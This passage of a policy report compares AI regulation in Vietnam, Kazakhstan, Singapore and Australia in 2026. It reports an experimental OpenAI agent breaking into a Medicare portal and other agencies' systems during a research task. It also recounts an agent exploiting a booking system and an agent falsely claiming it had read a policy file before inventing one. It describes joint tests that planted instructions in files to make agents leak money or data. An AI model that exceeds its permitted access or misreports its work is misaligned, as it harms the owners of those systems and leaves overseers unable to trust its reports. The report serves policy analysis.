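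Liability rules can also reduce the need for technical expertise. Because a Vietnamese bank must pay for damage from a high-risk system even when it followed the rules, the customer doesn't have to prove which part of the software failed. In Kazakhstan she would normally have to prove fault, which Khamidullina and Greshnikov consider virtually impossible for harm caused by complex machine learning. Yekaterina Smyshlyaeva, a former deputy who helped to draft the law, told Shpakov of the newspaper Vremya that whoever has to make a decision is responsible for its quality, while the contract divides responsibility for the system itself. This arrangement helps the parties to the contract more than the customer. Rustembekova and Zhagalov propose liability without fault for owners and operators of AI systems. In a country with few specialists, such liability might achieve more than another set of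 technical requirements.

### The four questions

Both laws are in force. In Vietnam, systems in use before March 2026 have until March 2027 to comply, or September 2027 in health, education and finance.

A frontier developer that offers a chatbot in Vietnam must classify, notify, label and report like any other provider, but it has no duty to test its model for dangerous capabilities. In Kazakhstan, the developer may count as an owner with general duties to manage risk, but it is unclear how the law applies to a company abroad.

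The law firms that follow the two laws describe no inspections, suspensions or fines under either. In June 2026, Khamidullina and Greshnikov found court practice on AI undeveloped. Neither they nor the Vietnamese firms name a developer that has changed its safety practice. Both countries require machine-readable marks, but the EU has required largely the same marks of new generative AI systems since August 2026, so even a developer that added them this year would have had that much larger market in mind.

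## Singapore: voluntary standards and testing in place of a general law

Singapore has no general AI law and has published guidance since 2019 instead. Companies can follow its model frameworks, test their systems with its software and hire testers accredited by a foundation that the government set up, but no AI law requires them to. The government also runs joint tests with other countries and signs agreements with American developers. In autumn 2026, after AI agents broke into several organisations abroad, ministers began to speak of stronger safeguards, but they had not proposed a bill by early November.

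### Why Singapore has not legislated

In July 2026 the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) told Parliament that the need to regulate depends on how people deploy a technology, what harm it may do and whether existing measures work against that harm (MDDI, 2026). If existing measures do not work and the government can design a suitable response, it acts on that particular harm. As a result, Singapore has a handful of laws about elections, scams or hiring that also cover AI.

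Another reason is that testing is still immature. In February 2026, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked xAI's chatbot Grok, the MP Cai Yinzhou asked whether Singapore would require content filters and watermarks for high-risk AI tools, and how it would audit models against its own framework. MDDI replied that testing standards and technical solutions were still developing. The EU postponed its own high-risk rules because standards were lacking, which makes this answer somewhat more credible.

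The ministry also uses guidelines as a trial run for rules. Companies do not have to follow them at first, but regulators learn from the responses what a later policy should contain. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the financial regulator, consulted on guidelines for managing AI risk and has since issued them. It plans to ask banks in 2027 what further guidance they need on AI agents. The health ministry has updated its guidelines on AI in healthcare.

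Singapore also has an economic motive, since it wants to be a regional centre for AI business. Its officials usually present safety measures as a way to give companies the confidence to adopt AI.

These are the main binding laws that the ministry names when MPs ask what covers AI:

| Law | Where it touches AI |
|---|---|
| Personal Data Protection Act | Personal data that AI systems use |
| Workplace Fairness Act (not yet in force in July 2026) | Employers must hire fairly and on merit, whether or not they use AI |
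| Online Criminal Harms Act | Police can disrupt scams that use AI |
| Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act | Misuse of generated or manipulated content about candidates during elections |

MDDI (2025) also listed the Broadcasting Act and an online safety bill that was then pending. None of these laws sets duties specific to developers of frontier models. They also protect people assessed by AI systems less than Brazil's bill would. Once the Workplace Fairness Act takes effect, a job applicant rejected by biased software could accuse the employer of discrimination. But when the MP Alex Yeo asked whether the ministry would require human oversight of fully automated decisions such as hiring, it did not commit to doing so.

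### The governance frameworks

Singapore published its first Model AI Governance Framework in January 2019 and a second edition a year later. It recommends that companies make AI decisions explainable, transparent and fair, and give named people responsibility for them. A version for generative AI followed in 2024 and was the first to deal at length with model developers. It recommends that they disclose basic safety information, similar to a food label, report incidents and use third-party testers. If Singapore had made these recommendations law, the result would have been close to the EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models.

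The newest framework is for AI agents, which can change a database or spend money without waiting for a person. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media, developed it, and the digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched it in Davos on 22 January 2026. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a law firm's note, describes it as an extension of the general framework. Its advice covers four areas, as Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* lists them:

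- assess the risks in advance and limit the agent's powers
- make people accountable at critical points
- apply technical controls throughout the agent's life
- help users to act responsibly, through transparency and training

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle refunds. Under the first heading, the shop would decide which customer records the agent can read and how much it can pay out. Staff would have to approve any large or irreversible payment. The shop would test the agent before launch, monitor it afterwards, and tell customers they were dealing with an agent and what data it could see.

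Google is the most prominent firm to have worked with the framework. *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore's multi-layered approach* (Chee, 2026) reports that IMDA, the Cyber Security Agency and the government's technology agency are putting it into practice with Google and other partners by testing agents in sandboxes, which are closed environments where a mistake does no damage. Google and the three agencies also wrote a white paper for governments that want to use agents, according to AAP's *Singapore Deepens AI Ecosystem with Global Collaborators to Accelerate Real-World Deployment*. Google is a frontier developer, but this cooperation covers how organisations deploy agents, not how Google trains or tests Gemini.

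IMDA updated the framework on 20 May 2026 with case studies and advice from more than 50 organisations. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the additions cover groups of agents that work together, agents supplied by another firm, and automation bias (people's tendency to approve whatever a machine suggests). A partner at the law firm Rajah & Tann was one of the contributors, according to the firm's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*. Companies and their advisers thus help write the voluntary guidance meant for them, and their involvement probably makes it more practical and less demanding.

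The framework is meant for accidents like a recent leak at Bee Cheng Hiang, a Singaporean food chain. An employee used an AI-written script to email customers and exposed more than 95,000 of their addresses. Preventing the leak would not have required any change by a frontier developer.

### AI Verify and the testing industry

In 2022 the government launched AI Verify, a set of tools that companies use to test their own AI systems. The software measures properties such as fairness and robustness, and a checklist covers the company's procedures. The company gets a report it can show to customers, but no pass mark or certificate. A companion tool called Moonshot tests language models with large sets of questions and hostile prompts.

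Singapore is now trying to turn these tools into common practice. In April 2026 IMDA and the trade agency Enterprise Singapore proposed an international standard for testing generative AI. On 14 October IMDA published a starter kit for testing agents, with four steps: identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and logs, then keep monitoring and retesting. Testers are meant to examine everything an agent does during a task. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave the example of an agent that exploited a flaw in a gym's booking system to remove someone else from a waiting list. A tester who looked only at the final result might have seen a successful booking.

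The AI Verify Foundation began accrediting testing firms on the same day. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) names the first five as AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Accreditation lasts a year and covers only the kinds of test a firm has proved it can do competently. IMDA also set up a taskforce on AI-enabled cyberattacks against telecoms and media companies, which will report in the first half of 2027.

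Accrediting evaluation firms is useful preparation for a law requiring independent evaluation, whether or not Singapore ever passes one. A country could hardly enforce such a law without qualified evaluators.

### What the safety institute has found

Singapore's AI Safety Institute, based at Nanyang Technological University, does the research for this work. It belongs to an international network of similar bodies that test models together. According to Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the network's exercise on agents was its third, after rounds in November 2024 and February 2025.

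*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine participants, including Japan, Kenya and the European Commission, ran the tests. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cyberattacks. In Singapore's part, the testers gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The models used simulated tools, such as email, so their actions had no effect outside the test.

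Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others the request was harmless, but a file that the agent had to read contained a planted instruction to send the user's money or private data to a stranger. A third kind required judgement, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them included a password. People marked the whole run as a pass or a fail, and two other language models marked it separately so that the institutes could see whether models could replace human markers.

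The larger, closed model passed about 46 percent of the tasks on average, and the smaller, open-weight model passed about 23 percent. In an earlier exercise with ordinary conversation, the best pass rates reached about 99 percent. The automated marks differed from the human ones in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the model and language, and were usually too lenient.

The pass rates exaggerate the danger somewhat, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or being unable to finish it. In English, about 30 percent of the harmless tasks ended in such execution failures. The testers ran each combination of model and language only once, and a few agents identified the environment as fake. Seah and colleagues consider the lessons about method more important than the scores.

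Singapore then repeated part of the exercise with South Korea, using more realistic office tasks and no malicious users. Both institutes ran the same 11 scenarios ten times on each of three models, 660 runs in all. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) gives these results:

| Model | Fully safe runs, Singapore | Fully safe runs, South Korea | Fully safe and correct, Singapore | Fully safe and correct, South Korea |
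|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (larger, closed) | 57% | 35% | 39% | 8% |
| B (larger, open-weight) | 36% | 14% | 14% | 3% |
| C (smaller, open-weight) | 14% | 3% | 2% | 0% |

In one run, an agent could not open the file containing the company's data-sharing policy. It falsely reported reading the file, made up a policy and followed it.

The gap in scores between the two countries matters at least as much as the leaks. The institutes agreed on the scenarios and models but got very different scores because each had built its own test environment. If a law had required agents to be fully safe in half of all runs, Model A would have passed in Singapore and failed in Seoul. This strengthens the ministry's argument that testing standards are not ready for legislation, at least for agents. The argument does not apply to simpler duties, such as reporting an incident, which need no agreed test score.

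The institutes also withheld the names of the models in both exercises. That may make it easier to share results, but customers cannot use the results to choose a safer product, and the public cannot tell whether a developer fixed anything afterwards.

### The change of tone in autumn 2026

On 17 September, Teo compared AI with civil aviation in a LinkedIn post, saying passengers expect to arrive safely because hundreds or thousands of standards and regulations govern how companies build and maintain aircraft and run airports. "In time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI," she wrote, according to AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026). She also thought the safeguards needed more time for research and testing.

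Aviation rules are binding, and a manufacturer needs a certificate before its aircraft can carry passengers, whereas Singapore's AI testing toolkit has no pass mark. But Singapore doesn't build airliners, and like most countries it relies heavily on the manufacturer's home regulator and on international standards. If AI followed the same pattern, Singapore would need the US government to certify frontier models, or a treaty. In September, Singapore proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety.

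By 2 October Teo was calling frontier developers' safeguards important but insufficient. On 6 October she told Parliament in a written reply that Singapore was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI and that no government agency had reported a cyberattack by an unsupervised agent.

This review is easy to overinterpret, because it was already at least a year old by October 2026. On 7 October, Tan Kiat How, the senior minister of state, told MPs that the risks of agents were "extensions of existing challenges" and that the government was reviewing how to adapt its frameworks, according to *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; safeguards under review* (Tan, 2026) in The Business Times. MDDI had given Parliament a nearly identical answer in October 2025. Teo's promise to study stronger safeguards for high-risk uses goes a little further, but nobody has published the study's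 scope or a deadline.

On 13 October K Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and other firms at a cybersecurity conference in Singapore and made his requests to them directly. His main demand was immediate transparency, because governments need to know in real time what has happened. He also asked for early warning of incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026). He told reporters that governments now depend on the big technology companies and have little choice but to cooperate with them.

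In November Jasmin Lau, another senior minister of state, told Parliament that people must be able to identify an AI agent and find out what it may do and who is responsible for it. The financial regulator is building a system to check an agent's authority before the agent makes a transaction. IMDA is working with Google, Cloudflare and others on using the internet's address system to identify agents, according to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026). Singapore also plans to promote common testing tools when it chairs ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, in 2027.

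### Adviser or regulator

The argument for Singapore's approach is that a state of about six million people would gain little by regulating, because a frontier developer could leave its market and lose almost nothing. A government that tests well, gives practical advice and doesn't threaten anyone might instead get information and access that a small regulator would never be given. The agreements Singapore signed in 2026 allow a first test of this claim.

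The first agreement was with OpenAI, on 20 May. The company committed more than 300 million Singapore dollars to a partnership that includes its first applied AI laboratory outside the United States, more than 200 planned jobs, training and wider access to its tools. The agreement is industrial policy, and the three areas of cooperation listed in MDDI's *Singapore signs first Memorandum of Understanding with OpenAI* (2026) do not include safety testing or access for the safety institute.

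In a safety agreement on 12 June, IMDA and Microsoft committed to do joint research on agents, share information and develop a policy framework for "trusted access" to frontier models, according to TechNode Global. The background was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find unknown software flaws by itself. A month earlier, Louis Chua of the opposition Workers' Party had asked whether the government could assess the model's abilities (Workers' Party, *Written Answers to WP's Oral Questions and Written Questions*, 2026). *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026) presents the agreement as a step towards testing such models, though it commits the partners only to exploring access, not to granting it.

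Anthropic's agreement of 14 October goes furthest. The company promised technical exchanges with the government to evaluate its models for safety and security (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*). The agreement also covers incident response (CNA, 2026, *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government*). It comes closest to a success for the adviser's approach. South Korea's Article 32 is binding, but no Korean source reports a comparable commitment under it.

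There are reasons to discount the agreement. Anthropic signed it on the day it opened an office in Singapore, and *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the company announced neither a sum of money nor a headcount. *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models 'on soil' in Singapore* (Young and Yeo, 2026) reports that it has no current plans for a research operation there. "Technical exchanges" could mean that Singaporean testers examine a model before release, or that the two sides compare methods. Singapore's appeal as a business centre may explain the agreement just as well as its reputation for good advice.

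Regulating AI does not seem to exclude a country from technical cooperation. South Korea's institute worked on the same tests as Singapore's, and the European Commission took part in the larger exercise while preparing to enforce the AI Act. The Commission can demand documents and access to a model, while Singapore has to ask for them, and a company is least likely to agree when it has something embarrassing to hide.

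Good relations with developers also don't protect Singapore from US decisions. In June the American government barred foreign access to Anthropic's two most advanced models. When an MP asked how Singapore would secure access in future, MDDI answered that export controls and geopolitics would continue to affect access, and that the country should be realistic. It planned to work with several providers and make the most of the models still available, which it thought were sufficient for most uses.

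### Rules that bind nobody

In May 2026 Sylvia Lim, a Workers' Party MP, asked what would cause the government to turn the framework for agents into enforceable standards in high-risk sectors. MDDI repeated the framework's advice on human review and promised to monitor and adjust the framework, but named no trigger for making it enforceable. Without one, a company that ignores the voluntary framework has little reason to worry.

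In October Alex Yam asked whether developers had to notify the authorities promptly of incidents, since OpenAI had taken weeks to tell Australia about a breach by one of its agents. Tan Kiat How replied that Singapore "certainly welcomes" it when frontier companies take responsibility, but that organisations must defend themselves and cannot wait for a warning, because criminals can adapt publicly available models, according to AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026). His argument is right about anonymous attackers, but it doesn't justify letting a known company that discovers its own agent inside a Singaporean system decide when to report it. The government is reviewing its incident-reporting rules and could add a duty on developers to them without passing a general AI law.

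The frameworks can have an effect without penalties, because a sector regulator can build them into its supervision of banks or power companies, and a customer can write them into a contract. Both routes affect organisations that deploy AI in Singapore much more than the firms that train the models.

### The four questions

Singapore's AI frameworks are in use but have no legal force, and its narrow laws that affect AI were not written for frontier models. Neither the frameworks nor the laws require frontier developers to test their models, report incidents or let anyone examine the models.

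Google has tested agents under the Singaporean framework, and Anthropic has promised to discuss evaluations of its models. But there is no public example of a frontier developer adopting a Singaporean standard for its own models worldwide, or delaying or changing a release because of what Singapore's testers found. Anthropic's promise was seven weeks old in early December, and it will be stronger evidence of changed practice if the safety institute publishes a result that names the model.

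## Australia: mandatory rules after an OpenAI agent's breach

Australia plans to regulate frontier developers because an OpenAI agent broke into a government website. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the plan on 10 November 2026, nearly five months after the breach and two months after OpenAI reported it. The government intends to introduce a bill in 2027, but OpenAI has already apologised, sent an executive to answer a parliamentary committee's questions and promised changes. That is a more visible reaction than South Korea's law has produced since January.

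### Policy before the breach

Australia had already considered binding rules and decided against them. In September 2024 the government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, such as testing, human oversight and record-keeping, and wanted to apply them to general-purpose models too. The National AI Plan of December 2025 set the guardrails aside and relied mainly on existing law. In April 2026 the government still relied on "ongoing review and adaptation of laws" to protect people, according to its *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026).

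The government returned to binding rules in July 2026, but for data centres. In a speech on 15 July, Albanese proposed requiring operators of large data centres to put as much electricity into the grid as they use, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026), a law firm's briefing. The government also set up an Office of AI to coordinate policy. Its plan covered copyright, education, jobs and energy, according to SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026). By early October the consultation on the mandatory standards also covered the safety of frontier models, according to International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026). The government was therefore already preparing standards to which it could add duties for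 developers when the breach became public.

### The breach and the warning

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's universal healthcare system, and copied internal files. OpenAI had asked it to find out how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in Victoria. The model was for internal use only and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products, according to a company statement reported in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). It was the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

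OpenAI's models also reached the systems of the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, the Victorian health department and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The company has found no sign that the models obtained any individual's medical or crime records. The material they downloaded from the institute appears to have been public.

The dates below come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in Parliament in November. The dates when OpenAI told the other bodies come from Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026).

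| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The model enters the Medicare portal |
| July | OpenAI starts reviewing old training and test runs after its models breach Hugging Face |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the Medicare breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and tells the Victorian health department |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia see the email |
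| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal |
| 18 September | OpenAI tells the crime statistics bureau |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office |
| 24 September | OpenAI tells the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes its apology |

OpenAI sent its first warning, an email about a "security vulnerability", to an address for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. In the email, OpenAI's security team wrote that the company had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords. But the company's public apology 18 days later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

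Another nine days passed after the email arrived before Australia's AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard of the breach, at about the same time as the prime minister's office. Officials at Services Australia had treated it as an ordinary security flaw, which is how OpenAI had described it.

Albanese called the direct implications minor and said that nobody's personal details appeared to have been taken. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) later reviewed the incident. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* agrees that the immediate effects mattered less than what the breach revealed about the country's preparedness. It finds that the government's procedures work well for malicious attacks but were not designed for incidents like this one. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, told reporters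 that the review showed Australia had very good cyber protections, a summary that omits this gap in the procedures.

### The plan of 10 November

Under Albanese's plan, a new regulator would enforce mandatory standards on every frontier developer operating in Australia. The AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, would test the models. The regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that break the standards, refuse independent checks or fail to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

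The government is considering six obligations for developers, which Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a post on a site that tracks AI incidents, lists from the Guardian's report:

- maintain security controls at all stages of development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
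- allow independent evaluation of their models
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes

Albanese told reporters that the standards would require security controls, incident reports and independent evaluation, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), so these three requirements are the most certain.

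Most items on the list have a counterpart in the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53. A duty to let a public body test the model is less common, and neither SB 53 nor South Korea's Article 32 contains one.

The plan builds on the rapid review, which the government ordered in September. PM&C carried it out with the security agencies, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. The government published its 18 recommendations on 10 November and held back the full text at first, which Albanese suggested was for reasons of national security. The recommendations that matter most to developers are these:

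- Recommendation 1: exchange information and staff with frontier developers, and work with a taskforce that OpenAI has promised to set up.
- Recommendation 2: encourage the companies to do research, training and safety work in Australia, in order to gain leverage over them.
- Recommendation 3: consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time, including misaligned behaviour (conduct that conflicts with the developer's intentions).
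- Recommendation 4: explore ways to support prompt reporting of incidents and near misses, such as legal protection for those who disclose them.
- Recommendation 8: consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches of the rules, and a new offence for companies that fail to prevent harm by their models.

The review also tells the government to share information faster between agencies, replace outdated technology and connect fewer of its systems to the internet.

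The government has accepted all 18 recommendations, but several, including those on reporting and criminal law, commit it only to "consider" or "explore" a measure. Albanese made firmer promises of a regulator and compulsory notification in his announcement.

### What the bill still has to settle

The government has not published the size of the penalties or the deadline for reporting an incident. It also needs a legal definition of the companies it wants to regulate. Official documents describe frontier AI as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current capability, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press report. This description would cover a highly capable model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, which South Korea's threshold excludes. But a developer can't use it to calculate whether the law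 applies, and a company facing a large penalty would probably dispute it in court. The regulator could avoid the dispute by publishing a list of the models it considers frontier models, as the European Commission can by designating them.

The words "operating in Australia" will matter as much. OpenAI has an office in Sydney and many customers in the country, so it would clearly be covered. The standards might not apply to a developer with no customers or staff in Australia, even if an agent it was testing broke into an Australian website.

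The standards may cover incidents during testing better than the EU's AI Act does. The Medicare breach happened while OpenAI was training and evaluating a model that it didn't intend to release, so the research exemptions in the EU's Act and Brazil's bill would probably exempt it. Australia's proposed duty to maintain security covers "all stages", which should include an internal test. But when reporters asked Albanese whether the June breach would have violated the new laws, he did not answer directly.

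### The offence of failing to prevent harm

It is unclear whether the Medicare breach broke any Australian law, according to the Associated Press. Federal hacking offences generally require that a person intended to access a computer and knew the access was unauthorised. A model is not a person, and OpenAI has said the breach was unintentional. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

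The offence in Recommendation 8 would apply to a company responsible for developing a model that engages in harmful conduct, if the company fails to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. This would change what a prosecutor has to prove, shifting the focus from the company's intentions to its precautions. Australia has had a comparable offence since 2024 for companies that fail to prevent bribery abroad, so this part of the plan is closer to Australian corporate law than to any foreign AI law.

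If the offence had existed in June, the dispute would have been about harm and precautions, since OpenAI had developed the model. Because "harmful conduct" has no definition yet, OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that taking internal files and aggregate statistics from a portal did no real harm. A prosecutor could have pointed out that OpenAI let a model with reduced safeguards reach live government websites, and that it tightened its network restrictions soon afterwards. OpenAI could have replied that nobody expected a research task about skin medicines to end in a break-in, but according to the review, people had warned about incidents of this kind months earlier, which weakens that reply.

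Recommendations 4 and 8 conflict. Services Australia learned of the intrusion from OpenAI's email, and might never have found out if the company had not searched its own records. If a company's report can become evidence for prosecuting it, the company has a reason to search less carefully or to describe an intrusion as a vulnerability. Recommendation 4 would therefore give developers something like Australia's "limited use" protection, which restricts how agencies may use information that companies share about cyberattacks. Too much protection would make the offence useless, since the developer usually holds most of the evidence. A sensible compromise would protect the contents of prompt reports but still allow the prosecution of companies that hide incidents or delay reporting them. The government has not said whether it will adopt such a compromise.

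### Australia's leverage

Australia is a more valuable market to OpenAI than its population of under 30 million suggests. It is among the company's top ten markets for paying subscribers, and its weekly ChatGPT users more than doubled in a year, according to Mediaweek's *OpenAI expands to Sydney despite company’s ‘code red’ call*. OpenAI would be reluctant to lose this market, and a regulator can serve legal notices at its Sydney office. But the threat of exclusion is weaker than these figures imply, because Albanese also tells voters that AI offers generational opportunities, and shutting out a leading model would do some immediate harm to Australian businesses.

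Data centres may offer more leverage. AI companies see Australia as a good place to build them because of its land and renewable energy, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). OpenAI (2025) launched a national programme for Australia that includes support for AI infrastructure. In September 2026, the government asked for views on AI training and large data centres in PM&C's consultation paper *Getting it right* (2026). The government could make approval of a large site depend on the developer's safety record.

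Recommendation 2 rests on this reasoning, but the government gains leverage only after a company has invested. Before then, the company can compare Australia with other hosts, and strict rules may put it off. Albanese's ministers also face local opposition to data centres and disputes over energy and copyright, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). If the bill combines these issues with frontier safety, they could delay the safety rules, much as copyright held up Brazil's bill.

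Criminal law would add a threat that doesn't depend on market size. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, argues that the people in charge of AI companies should be criminally liable because it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". But the offence in Recommendation 8 is aimed at companies. OpenAI's executives also live in the United States, so enforcing a law that covered them personally would depend on extradition.

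So far, public pressure from the prime minister has worked fastest. Stanciuc reports that Albanese made the breach public during his trip to New York for the UN General Assembly. He also complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken too long to report it. About a week later, OpenAI had apologised, named the four agencies and confirmed that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, would appear before the parliamentary inquiry. Altman did not attend the hearing, according to *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026). A prime minister can apply this kind of pressure only after learning of an incident, and only if it is embarrassing enough to make headlines.

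### What OpenAI changed and promised

OpenAI changed how it runs its research by adding network restrictions, expanding its monitoring and introducing controls to block live internet access. These measures address the cause of the breach, and because they apply to OpenAI's own research systems, they also protect people outside Australia. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Kwon described them to the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 6 October, at a hearing where Anthropic also appeared.

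OpenAI also made promises specific to Australia in its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It promised to help develop practical ways for developers and governments to disclose and respond to such incidents. It also promised support for the affected agencies and money for cyber defence from a global fund of one billion dollars. The fund will give credits to Australian governments and businesses, so some of the compensation is help with security rather than cash. OpenAI is also setting up a taskforce of external Australian experts, which is due to propose better rules for reporting incidents before the end of 2026, while the government is writing its own.

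Australian pressure does not fully explain the research safeguards. OpenAI was already searching its records because of the Hugging Face breach in July, and that breach alone gave it good reason to tighten its test environment. In late September it also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had failed its internal safety standards. *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (The Straits Times, 2026) treats the cancellation as a separate matter. The taskforce and the apology, however, were plainly responses to Australian pressure.

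### The delay compared with a reporting duty

OpenAI took 83 days to report the Medicare breach to Services Australia. By its own account, it did not notice for the first 54 days what its model had done. It then knew for at least 29 days before reporting the breach.

The Australian duty has no deadline yet, but existing laws give an idea of what it might be. The table applies their deadlines to the breach, counting from 12 August, as if each law covered it.

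| Rule | Time allowed | Latest date for a report |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam's decree, urgent incidents | 72 hours | 15 August |
| Vietnam's decree, other incidents | 5 working days | 19 August |
| California's SB 53, no imminent danger to life | 15 days | 27 August |
| OpenAI's actual report | 29 days | 10 September |

OpenAI would have missed all three deadlines. Had it met even the most lenient one, Services Australia would have heard about the breach two weeks earlier. In October, MPs asked Singapore's government about the same delay, and it chose to welcome prompt notice but not require it.

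A reporting deadline that starts on discovery would not have helped with the first 54 days. Developers would need to monitor their training runs closely enough to notice an intrusion when it happens, which the proposed duty to maintain security controls could require. A reporting duty should also name the office that receives reports, so that a serious warning doesn't end up in an inbox for the public. Developers should have to correct their reports as they learn more, since OpenAI's first account of the credentials turned out to be wrong.

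### Objections

The chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, wanted clear requirements for the skills of independent testers and incident investigators, and asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" The society's members would benefit from such requirements, but the worry is reasonable, given how far Singapore's and South Korea's scores differed in their joint test. The review proposes sending officials to work inside frontier companies and bringing company staff into government. That would build expertise, though it could also leave the testers close to the firms they have to judge. The society's objection applies mainly to independent evaluation, since an official can check that a company reported a breach on time without being able to test a model.

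Cost is a weaker objection in Australia than it was in South Korea, where start-ups complained about labels and paperwork. The Australian plan covers only frontier developers, and no Australian start-up is one. The large American companies already write safety frameworks and report incidents under California's law, so a similar law in another country should cost them little if the requirements match. Taxpayers would have to pay for the regulator and the testers. Australians could also get new models later if the institute had to examine each one before its release there.

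Relations with Washington are harder to judge. The US government could respond to a large fine on an American developer with trade measures, or by restricting access as it did with Anthropic's models in June. Leicht's argument that Washington will not take foreign instruction on AI development applies to Australia as much as to the EU. Australia can reply that it has regulated American technology firms before. Its eSafety Commissioner, an office created in 2015, has enforced a ban on social media accounts for children under 16 since December 2025. However, the United States does not guard social media as a strategic technology in the way it guards frontier models. Australia's proposed duties are also close to California's, and it would be hard to call Australia protectionist for objecting to a break-in at its own health agency. Australia has also sought allies, and signed the September 2026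 call for international control of advanced AI.

Several Australian AI experts wanted the government to prosecute OpenAI. According to the Guardian, the company will face no criminal penalties over the breach, and Albanese gave no direct answer when asked whether this was because it had broken no law. A prosecution under the current offences would probably have failed for lack of intent, and a new offence should not apply to past conduct. A company that reports its own breach also has a claim to some leniency, but OpenAI's claim is weaker because it waited four weeks to report it and the review judged both the timing and the method of its disclosure inadequate.

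*OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (Pearlman, 2026) makes a broader criticism, describing gaps in Australia's own cyber defences. Rules for developers would not close these gaps. An anonymous criminal using a downloaded model could find the same weakness in the portal and would not report it. The review also makes this point, so the government has accepted that it needs to strengthen its own defences as well as regulate developers.

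### The four questions

Nothing in the plan of 10 November is in force. The government intends to introduce its bill in 2027, and both the standards and the offence could change before Parliament votes.

If the bill follows the announcement, it will put duties directly on frontier developers, including a duty to let a public body evaluate their models. No such duty exists now, and nobody has punished OpenAI for the breach.

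OpenAI adopted new research safeguards that apply beyond Australia after a breach that affected a government. The company had also had to answer for the Hugging Face breach in the preceding months. No Australian AI law played any part in the change. The bill will have more influence of its own if it gets developers to report breaches the press does not know about.

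## Finland, Norway and Singapore: joint calls for international control

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, a joint appeal to keep the most capable AI models under human control. Both countries are much smaller markets than Australia, so they tried diplomacy. The appeal is about a page long and is not binding. Five days later Singapore's foreign minister proposed a UN treaty on the same subject.

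### Why Støre and Stubb acted

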